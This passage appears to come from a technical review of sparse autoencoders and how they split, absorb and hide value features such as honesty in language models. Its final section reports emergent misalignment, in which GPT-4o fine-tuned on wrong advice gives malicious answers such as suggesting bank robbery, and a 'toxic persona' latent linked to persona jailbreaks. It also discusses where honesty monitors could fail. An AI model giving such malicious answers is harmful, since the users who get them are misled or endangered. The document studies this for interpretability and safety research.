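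Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. Much of the rest presumably comes from the other 879 latents, which represent in finer detail what the smaller SAE already represents.

Adding a reconstruction latent would count something twice, so Leask and colleagues swap it in instead. They link every pair of latents whose similarity is above the threshold, then swap each connected group together. These swaps almost always lowered the number of active latents. Some groups were ordinary splits, with one latent in the smaller dictionary and several in the larger. In others, a latent in the larger dictionary was linked to several in the smaller one, as a combination of them would be.

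In the invented grid of three values and ten contexts, for example, the latent for honesty in medicine, $(\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{c}_1)/\sqrt{2}$, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both the general honesty latent and the medicine latent, just above the 0.7 threshold. Such links join all thirty combination latents and all thirteen general ones into one connected group. Swapping that group lowers the number of active latents from two to one without changing the error.

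The grid also shows how the threshold could misclassify a latent. Suppose every input has a third part of equal length, such as a formal or casual tone. A latent for formal, honest medical advice then has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each of its three parts. A threshold of 0.7 would class it as novel, although it contains nothing that the general latents lack. With $n$ equal parts the similarity is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so even a threshold of 0.4 would class a combination of seven parts as novel. Shi and colleagues also note that the measured similarities form a continuous range, which the threshold divides in two.

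So 657 is not a count of newly discovered features. The fall in error is better evidence of discovery, because latents that only repeated what the smaller dictionary had would normally raise the error. A larger dictionary therefore both subdivides what the smaller one had and picks up things the smaller one missed. If the smaller dictionary has one latent for honest advice and the larger has three, the two extra latents might be pieces of the old one or aspects of honesty that the smaller dictionary could not reconstruct. Counting latents can't distinguish these cases, but stitching can help.

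### Meta-SAEs: taking latents apart

If many latents in a large dictionary are combinations, we should be able to separate them into their components. Leask and colleagues tried this by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They call the new SAE a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to represent each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

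These decompositions often make sense. The meta-latents for the Albert Einstein latent include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Those for the rugby latent include sport, Ireland and words that start with R. Those for the Android operating system latent include mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

To check this on a larger sample, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general subject, such as sport, would often have been enough. The test shows that the meta-latents are usually about the right subject,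 but a decomposition could pass even if it left out much of the latent's meaning.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE then reconstructed the decoder directions only slightly worse. Much of what looks specific in a large SAE can therefore be built from directions that a small SAE also learns.

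The meta-SAE explains only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, though this is well above chance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, and training would raise this somewhat. In the invented grid, however, thirteen meta-latents with two active at a time would explain all of the variance. Either real latents are not pure combinations of a few parts, or the meta-SAE was too small or too sparse to find all the parts.

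The other 45% may reflect a direction the model has specifically for Einstein, which no mixture of scientist and German would supply. It could also reflect more shared parts, which the meta-SAE left out because it could use only about four. Or some of it may be noise from training the original SAE, with no role in the language model.

This uncertainty matters for values. Suppose a latent for honest medical advice decomposes into honesty and medicine, with 45% left over. Someone who thinks medical honesty is a shard of its own could say that it is in the leftover part, while someone who accepts the unification claim could say that the leftover part does nothing, and the percentage fits both views. One could steer the model with the leftover part alone to see whether it changes the honesty of medical answers, but the meta-SAE experiments, as Shi and colleagues note, reconstruct decoder weights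 without testing activations or interventions.

### The same size with a different random seed

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents, because training starts from random weights set by a random seed. If changing the seed alters the latents as much as changing the size does, a split seen between one small and one large dictionary may have little to do with size.

Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained with different seeds. In these SAEs, size affected the share of matching latents much more than the seed did. At the 0.7 threshold, 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in the other, compared with 57% when they went from 768 latents to 1,536.

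Other SAEs are far less consistent across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

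| Study | Model | Dictionary sizes | What differs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 768 and 1,536 | size | 57% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 and 3,072 | seed | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 and 32,768 | seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 and 131,072 | seed | 30% |

The difference in criteria probably explains little of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share of matches when they let several latents share a partner. The type of SAE and the size of the dictionary seem to matter more. The 94% comes from small SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the low figures come from large TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones and that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. We would expect overlap to rise if larger dictionaries were converging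 on one fixed list of features.

The latents that appear under only one seed are often easy to interpret. One fired on "the" and other common words in legal and formal text, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. Like the latent for "the" in mathematical prose, it represents something general in a particular context. Its partner in the other SAE fired on punctuation and short linking words, and the alignment between the two was only 0.27. So if one large dictionary has a latent for honest legal advice, another of the same size may not.

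Some latents depend on the seed much more than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent reappears. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

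Each unstable latent matters less than a stable one. Unstable latents fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable latent to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The descriptions of unstable latents are also more superficial. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

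As a group, though, the unstable latents have directions that lie mostly in a limited part of the activation space, which is much the same from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues think that the SAEs find the same region each time but divide it up differently. They showed that this can happen with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but a latent for one of its features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this explanation may not cover every unstable latent in a real model.

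Suppose a model represents honesty in a plane, with medical honesty at one angle, legal honesty at another and other kinds in between. One SAE might divide the plane into three latents and another into five, at different angles. Counting latents would give different results for the two SAEs, but comparing the planes would give the same result. The unification claim can therefore hold after a change of seed if "one representation" means one subspace, even where it would fail if the phrase meant one latent.

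Comparing sizes therefore also requires comparing seeds. When seeds disagree on 58% or 70% of latents, as they did for Paulo and Belrose, we cannot tell from one small dictionary and one large one whether the extra honesty latents came from the extra width. L1 dictionaries are safer in this respect but reconstruct the activations less accurately. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, an L1 SAE had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents.

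### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give reasons to be careful about finding a split more convincing because each new latent has a clear description and works as a classifier. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with limits on what the SAEs could learn. In one version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random.

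The restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on common tests. Descriptions of their latents were 87% accurate at predicting when the latents fired, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs. When the task was to recognise a concept such as sentiment from a single latent, restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and ordinary ones 0.72. On a causal test, in which swapping latent activations should change one fact about a city and leave the others alone, restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. One latent in a restricted SAE was described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which sounds like a latent for a value.

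Some of this is less surprising than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a latent a fair amount of freedom. A latent that starts out perpendicular to a feature of the model can still turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6, which would count as a match under the 0.4 threshold that Leask and colleagues used for Gemma. The encoder also trains freely in this version, so it can learn when each latent should fire. The SAEs with a completely fixed decoder had less freedom, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction (0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE) and on the causal test (0.57 to 0.62). They still matched ordinary SAEs at recognising concepts in one setting, but with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often track a concept by chance.

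Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs, and other tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2 small completed sentences about one person giving something to another. An SAE with a fixed random decoder was much worse than trained SAEs at controlling which name the model produced.

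Matching across seeds should also expose the restricted SAEs. If latents from two of them start in unrelated directions and both turn as far as the restriction allows towards the same feature, their similarity is only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, well below 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar when they trained ordinary SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share of latents collapsed, though many still had descriptions that scored well. A persuasive description of a latent as "honesty in law" is therefore weak evidence that the model has such a feature, and finding the same latent under several seeds is better evidence.

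### Carrying this over to values

The mechanism should carry over to values, since the training loss does not depend on whether a latent is about San Francisco or honesty. The percentages may differ for values, because unstable latents tend to be about word fragments and punctuation, and a latent for honesty could well belong to the stable half. This is a guess, since Gerasimov and colleagues did not sort latents by whether they concerned values.

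We also don't know whether the latents that result from a split do different things in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an example in GPT-2 small. In sentences about giving, one relevant property is the order of two names, which has only two possible values. An SAE spread this property over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no recognisable theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. The model seems unlikely to have ten separate representations of name order, but Shi and colleagues found no study that tested whether the ten latents have distinct effects.

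## General latents that fail to fire, and dictionaries designed to prevent it

When an SAE absorbs a value, the general latent doesn't fire in some contexts where the value is present, because a more specific latent carries the general direction there. To detect this in a real model, a researcher must know whether the feature should be present in each input. That is hard for honesty, because people disagree about which answers are honest. Chanin and colleagues studied spelling instead, where the correct label is clear (for example, "short" starts with S).

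### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, so the correct next token was the new word's first letter. The model does this well. They used its activations on the new word to train a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. For each probe, they found the SAE latent with the most similar encoder direction. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

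Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but no SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were seldom wrong when they fired, but they failed to fire on many words that began with their letter. In SAEs with a high L0, they fired on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones.

Latent 6510 in one layer-3 SAE looks like a latent for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of S-words on which it fires), is 0.81 out of 1. A latent that never fired on a wrong word but missed about a third of the S-words would score the same. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly.

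A different latent, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", so a researcher would probably label it "short" without examining it further. But its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. Although that is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

To check whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched off one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the letter S minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The S direction therefore accounts for nearly all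 of the latent's effect on spelling, even though its cosine similarity with the decoder direction is 0.12, which means it makes up only about 1.4% of that direction's squared length.

A latent can thus have the right decoder direction and still be a poor detector. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from a toy experiment by Bal, in which the true features are known. A well-trained dictionary had latents whose directions closely matched 22 features (cosine similarity above 0.9), but two of these latents never fired when their feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17 features.

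### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a measure they could apply to hundreds of SAEs. For each letter, the procedure is as follows.

1. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the one that predicts it best, and add another if that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent but the probe gives the right letter. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
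3. On each of these words, estimate how much switching off each latent would lower the model's score for the right letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

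The first step excludes ordinary splitting from the count. One layer-0 SAE has a latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". Using both instead of one raises the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. This kind of split does little harm, because a researcher can easily find both latents and combine them. The "short" latent is harder to find because its label has nothing to do with spelling.

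Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They say any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 would work about equally well, as would any gap in effect between 0.5 and 3.0.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, as the theory predicts. It varied a lot from letter to letter and showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in SAEs trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

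The rate can be large. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The paper uses a later version of the measure from the benchmark SAEBench. This version also counts words on which the main latents fire too weakly, so the figure is not comparable with rates from the original procedure.

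The original procedure undercounts absorption because it leaves out words on which the main latent still fires weakly and words on which absorption is spread across two or more specific latents. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer, so switching off latents on the word no longer changes the answer. Chanin and colleagues think that absorption continues in later layers, but they cannot show its causal effect with this procedure.

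Absorption also interferes with attempts to control the model's answers. In another experiment, researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. In the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. The swap worked better in narrower SAEs. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since switching off the S latent can't change the answer for "short" if that latent was already off.

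### An honesty latent that fires in seven contexts out of ten

Suppose a probe separates honest from dishonest answers in ten contexts. An SAE trained on the same layer has a latent that looks like general honesty, but it doesn't fire on honest answers in three of them: medicine, law and beekeeping. Someone who believes in separate shards might take this as evidence that honesty in those three contexts is something else, while someone who accepts the unification claim might attribute it to absorption.

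The original probe can't show whether the general latent should fire on honest beekeeping advice, because it was trained on all ten contexts and may have learned a separate cue for honesty about beekeeping. The first step is to train a new probe on only the seven contexts where the latent fires and test it on the other three. If the new probe fails on beekeeping, there is no evidence that honest beekeeping advice uses the shared direction, and the general latent may be correctly inactive there.

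If the new probe does work in a context, the next step is to find out which latents supply its direction there. Chanin and colleagues suggest a formula for this as an alternative to ablation. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe direction and $\mathbf{d}_l$ is the decoder direction of latent $l$, the latent's share of the probe direction in the activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\frac{f_l(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_l\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

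For honesty, it makes sense to compute the top and bottom of this fraction as differences between honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, so that whatever the answers share cancels out. The results might look like this, in arbitrary units.

| Context | Total along the probe direction | General latent | Largest other latent | Remaining latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
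| the seven others (average) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| medicine | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| law | 10 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| beekeeping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Medicine is a case of absorption, like the "short" example. The largest other latent there might be labeled "advice about prescriptions", with no mention of honesty. In law, many latents each supply a little of the total, and the original absorption rate would miss this because no single latent dominates. Beekeeping lacks the shared direction. In another context, most of the total could be in the last column, which would mean that the model represents honesty there but the SAE fails to reconstruct it.

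These shares only describe the activations, so the third step is to intervene by removing only the part of the prescription latent that lies along $\mathbf{p}$. Switching off the whole latent could make answers worse just by removing the medical content. If the answers become less honest but stay medical, the latent was carrying honesty in the way that latent 1085 carries the letter S. The researcher can then add the same amount back along the general latent's decoder direction. If honesty returns, that direction can have the same effect in medicine as it does elsewhere, as the unification claim predicts.

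This is harder than the spelling experiment, where the model's answer was a single letter. A researcher could ask the model to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer, or score whole answers and intervene on every token. As the layer-17 limit shows, intervening after the model has moved the information elsewhere would have no effect, and a researcher could mistake that for evidence of a separate shard.

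A monitor that relies on a general latent could also fail in the contexts that come up most often. Absorption can happen only in a context that has its own latent, and common contexts tend to get theirs first. We would therefore expect a general honesty latent to miss honesty in medicine before it misses honesty in beekeeping.

### Matryoshka SAEs

If absorption comes from the training loss, a different loss might prevent it. Bussmann and colleagues named their design after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and mark off several nested dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. On Gemma-2-2B, these contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, the main part of the loss is

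$$\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. If the smallest dictionary, made up of the first 2,048 latents, has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", its reconstruction gets worse when the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on the word "short".

The proof of absorption gives a sense of how much this helps. In that proof, $\delta$ measures how far a specific latent takes over the general direction $\mathbf{g}$, and any sparsity penalty, however small, pushes it all the way to 1. Suppose the general latent is in a small inner dictionary, the specific latent is only in the outer one, and the loss at each level includes an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$. When both features are present, the inner dictionary reconstructs only $(1-\delta)\mathbf{g}$, which adds $\delta^2$ to its squared error.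 The penalties at the two levels fall by $2\lambda\delta$ in total. The sum $\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta$ is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$, so with a penalty weight of 0.1 the general latent still fires at 90% of its full strength. (This keeps the decoder directions of the proof, so it ignores hedging.)

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data in which features form a tree and a child feature occurs only when its parent does. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost perfectly.

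They also looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

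The Matryoshka SAE also did better on two tests of whether one can remove a single concept without disturbing others. I put less weight on these tests because Shi and colleagues cite an audit of them in which a dictionary with exactly the right latent activations ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. The absorption result is more convincing because we know the correct first letter of each word. But Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption mainly on first letters, and a design that keeps a "starts with S" latent intact might not do the same for a latent that represents honesty.

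The small inner dictionaries are also prone to hedging because they are narrow, and the absorption rate does not measure this. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging. The general honesty latent may fire in all ten contexts and still partly represent medicine. Detecting this would require testing the latent on dishonest medical answers as well as honest ones.

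Hedging and absorption change the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds some of the child feature, so the latent fires more strongly when the child is present, while absorption subtracts some of it. Chanin and colleagues balanced the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0 on the inner dictionary led to absorption and a very large weight led to hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

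One experiment on Gemma-2-2B used five nested dictionaries and multiplied the loss weight by a constant at each step inwards. A constant of about 0.75, which gives the innermost dictionary about 0.32 times the weight of the full one, did better on several measures than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. But one weighting can't always cancel both problems for every feature. A setting that works for first letters may leave an honesty latent that fails to fire on some cases of honesty or that partly represents medicine, and we have no equivalent of the spelling test to check which has happened.

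### Trees and distilled cores

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from general to specific but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build these links into the dictionary. They divide the latents into levels and assign latents on the lower levels a parent higher up. A child can fire only if its parent fires:

$$f^*_{\text{child}}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(\mathbf{x}) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

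This prevents the failure in the "short" example, at least between a latent and its assigned parent, because "short" could fire only when "starts with S" also fired. The loss resembles that of a Matryoshka SAE and includes a reconstruction error for the first level alone, another for the first two levels together, and so on.

Every few thousand training steps, the procedure moves children that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Some latents can also end up with no parent, and these fire freely.

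Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs and clearly lower than in ordinary TopK SAEs, and reconstruction was better than in both. The main drawback is that more latents never fire, because a child latent with a badly chosen parent has few chances to fire. In a test with four levels, about 8% of the latents on one level were dead without reassignment and almost none were dead with it, but Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation.

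They also tested an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. Its inventors intended it to find hierarchies too. It had the best reconstruction of the designs compared, but more absorption than the ordinary TopK SAE. So neither a low reconstruction error nor a design's stated purpose reliably indicates whether the general latents are intact.

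Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose the general latents by how much they matter to the language model's predictions. They begin with a trained Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest dictionary. If $\mathbf{g}$ is now the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation, and $\bar{\mathbf{d}}_l$ is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length 1, the score on one token is

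$$|f_l(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{g}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{d}}_l|$$

A latent scores highly if it fires strongly and a small change along its direction would change the loss a lot. Martin-Linares and Ling take the 99th percentile of each latent's scores over many tokens, which favours latents that matter greatly on a few tokens over those that matter slightly on many. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total as the core of a new SAE. They copy and freeze the core's encoder directions, then retrain everything else, including the decoder, from random values. After seven rounds, they keep the 197 latents that were in the core after each of the last two rounds.

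New SAEs with this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but descriptions of their latents became much less accurate at the lowest L0 values. Finding the core takes seven full training runs, though training each later SAE takes no more compute than training a standard Matryoshka SAE. In the main comparison, the core latents did not count towards the sparsity limit, which gave the new SAEs an advantage, but the results looked similar when those latents did count.

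How well this works depends on the sparsity setting. In trials with a limit of 20 to 80 active latents per token, few core latents survived from one round to the next. Many survived at 160 and 320, but training broke down at 640. If general honesty were in the core at one setting but not at another, it would be hard to know which result to believe.

### Does the hierarchy belong to the model?

Someone who doubts that a chatbot represents honesty in general could object that these designs produce general latents because they are built to. A Tree SAE would have parent and child latents even if it were trained on a model with no hierarchy.

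A small calculation shows how far this objection goes for nested dictionaries. Suppose honest advice occurs in ten equally common contexts, one at a time. Its activation is a common part of length $c$ plus a part of length $s$ that is specific to the context, with all of these parts perpendicular to one another. The inner dictionary has room for one latent, which can serve any number $k$ of the contexts. The best such latent points along the average of their activations, and it lowers the average squared error by

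$$\frac{s^2 + k\,c^2}{10}$$

If the contexts have no common part, $c$ is 0 and the reduction is the same however many contexts the latent serves. The nested loss therefore does not inherently favour a general latent over a specific one, and an L1 penalty would favour a latent for a single context. If both parts have length 1, the reduction goes from 0.2 for one context to 1.1 for all ten, so a general latent is much better.

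But the common part can be very small. If it is a tenth as long as the specific part, serving all ten contexts still lowers the error slightly more than serving one (0.110 compared with 0.101, for $s = 1$). The common part might also have nothing to do with honesty, and could instead be the polite tone of someone giving advice. A general latent in a Matryoshka SAE is therefore some evidence that the contexts share something, but further tests are needed to learn what they share and how much.

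A useful control would be to train the same design on artificial data with no hierarchy and see whether it still produces convincing parents. Bussmann and colleagues' toy data contained a tree, so recovering it shows that the design can find a hierarchy, but not whether it also produces one where none exists. They also tested the design on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know which properties of the board to look for. The Matryoshka SAEs recovered those properties about as well as other designs, and slightly worse at high L0, so there was no sign that nesting brings a dictionary closer to what those models represent.

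The design of a Tree SAE guarantees that a child latent fires only when its parent does, but not that the two are related in meaning. In one Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired faintly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. By the usual criterion, the political latent would count as a child of the time latent. In another Tree SAE, a latent with no apparent meaning fired on about 20% of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many others. They also found a mismatched pair in a Matryoshka SAE, which allows a specific latent to fire without a general one.

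They therefore added a second condition. They trained a probe to detect when the child fires, and required the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe. Two latents for specific time words passed this test as children of the time latent, but the politics latent failed. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in other designs.

I don't think this comparison answers the objection. In a Tree SAE, the child's firing already depends on the parent's, so a probe trained to detect the child will partly detect whatever makes the parent fire. Cao and colleagues also argue mathematically that their loss pushes pairs towards meeting the second condition, so the comparison tests the design on something it was trained to do.

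They found better evidence, though they gave it less prominence, when they applied the same test to ordinary TopK SAEs, which have no levels or parents. The more reliably one latent fired whenever another did, the more often the pair also passed the test on directions. Training these SAEs doesn't specifically reward parent-child pairs, so this suggests that some of the hierarchy comes from the activations.

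Martin-Linares and Ling ran a different control for their core. They trained one SAE with the 197 distilled encoder directions and another with 197 random ones. The SAE with the random core stopped using it during training, while the other used its core throughout. This shows that the distilled directions are useful for reconstruction, but random directions are a weak baseline. The latents that lasted across rounds had also been copied from each round to the next, so their survival doesn't show that training would find them again independently. It would be stronger evidence if two distillations with different random seeds produced the same core.

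The first-letter experiment is still the most direct evidence that a general feature belongs to the model, because neither the labels nor the model's answers depended on how the dictionary was arranged. The S direction came from a probe trained on labelled words, and the SAE had no built-in hierarchy. Removing that direction from the "short" latent removed the latent's effect on spelling.

The same approach would distinguish a general honesty feature from a general latent that averages ten unrelated features. Suppose a researcher averages the honesty directions from the seven contexts where the latent fires and removes the result from the model's activations in medicine and law. If the directions share a common part and the model uses it, its answers there should become less honest. If the ten directions are all perpendicular to each other, the average of the seven is also perpendicular to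 the other three, so removing it should change nothing there.

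## Persona and value latents found in production models

In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

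We would expect this if the unification claim holds for bad behaviour, because training that strengthens the shared representation in one context would strengthen it in every context. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to search GPT-4o for the cause. They ended up with ten latents, several of them closely related, which raises the same question as the three latents for honest advice.

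### Ten latents in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, and let 64 latents fire on each token. They then fine-tuned the chatbot version on nine datasets. Eight contained obviously wrong advice in fields such as health, law and personal finance, and one contained insecure code.

Steering with all 2.1 million latents would take far too long, so they narrowed the list in stages. On 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, they measured how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning, averaged this over the nine models, and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that made it misbehave most. Then they tuned the strength separately for each latent, allowing at most 10% of the answers to become incoherent,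 and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these latents also made the fine-tuned models behave better.

Each latent's number is its rank by rise in activation. Latent #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, was the strongest for steering. Steering with it makes GPT-4o talk like a comically evil villain. In ordinary text, it fires most on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its peak activation scores 0.96 at separating these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts and 0.93 at separating them from other jailbreaks.

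Six of the other nine latents fire on sarcasm or something close to it. Latent #89 fires on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on sarcasm in reported speech, #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, and #340 on ironic descriptions of what not to do. Latents #249 and #269, which fire on understatement and scathing reviews, are less closely related to sarcasm. The remaining three fire on fiction and first-person narrative.

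The sarcasm latents look like the result of splitting one general sarcasm latent, but they differ by genre rather than subject. None of the ten is a latent for bad medical or legal advice, which would be the closest parallel to the invented chatbot.

The search may explain that. A latent that fires only on bad legal advice might have risen mainly in the one model trained on such advice, and the 44 prompts had no category for legal questions, so its average rise would probably have been too small for the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents on the fine-tuning data, and the toxic latent and the three main sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But this ranking was also an average, taken over all nine datasets. Averaging over contexts favours general latents, so these results are weak evidence about whether the dictionary also contains specific ones.

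### Do the ten latents amount to one representation?

Wang and colleagues compared the latents' decoder directions to check whether the latents were duplicates. The directions were significantly more similar than those of random latents, but not equivalent, and the four sarcasm latents were the most similar.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.1 is well above what two random directions would typically have. But if each direction is the sum of a common part and a perpendicular specific part, a similarity of 0.1 means that the common part is only a third as long as the specific one. This similarity is therefore consistent with either a shared value or separate shards.

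The behaviour of latent #10 across contexts is better evidence that something is shared. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whatever the subject of the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues also steered the original GPT-4o with #10 and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. It got better at predicting the wrong advice in every field and worse at predicting nearly all the correct advice. One direction therefore helps to produce bad advice about health, law and cars, so it comes close to having a single causal role. This may also explain why the effects of narrow training spread, since strengthening the latent lowers the training loss on any of the wrong-advice datasets.

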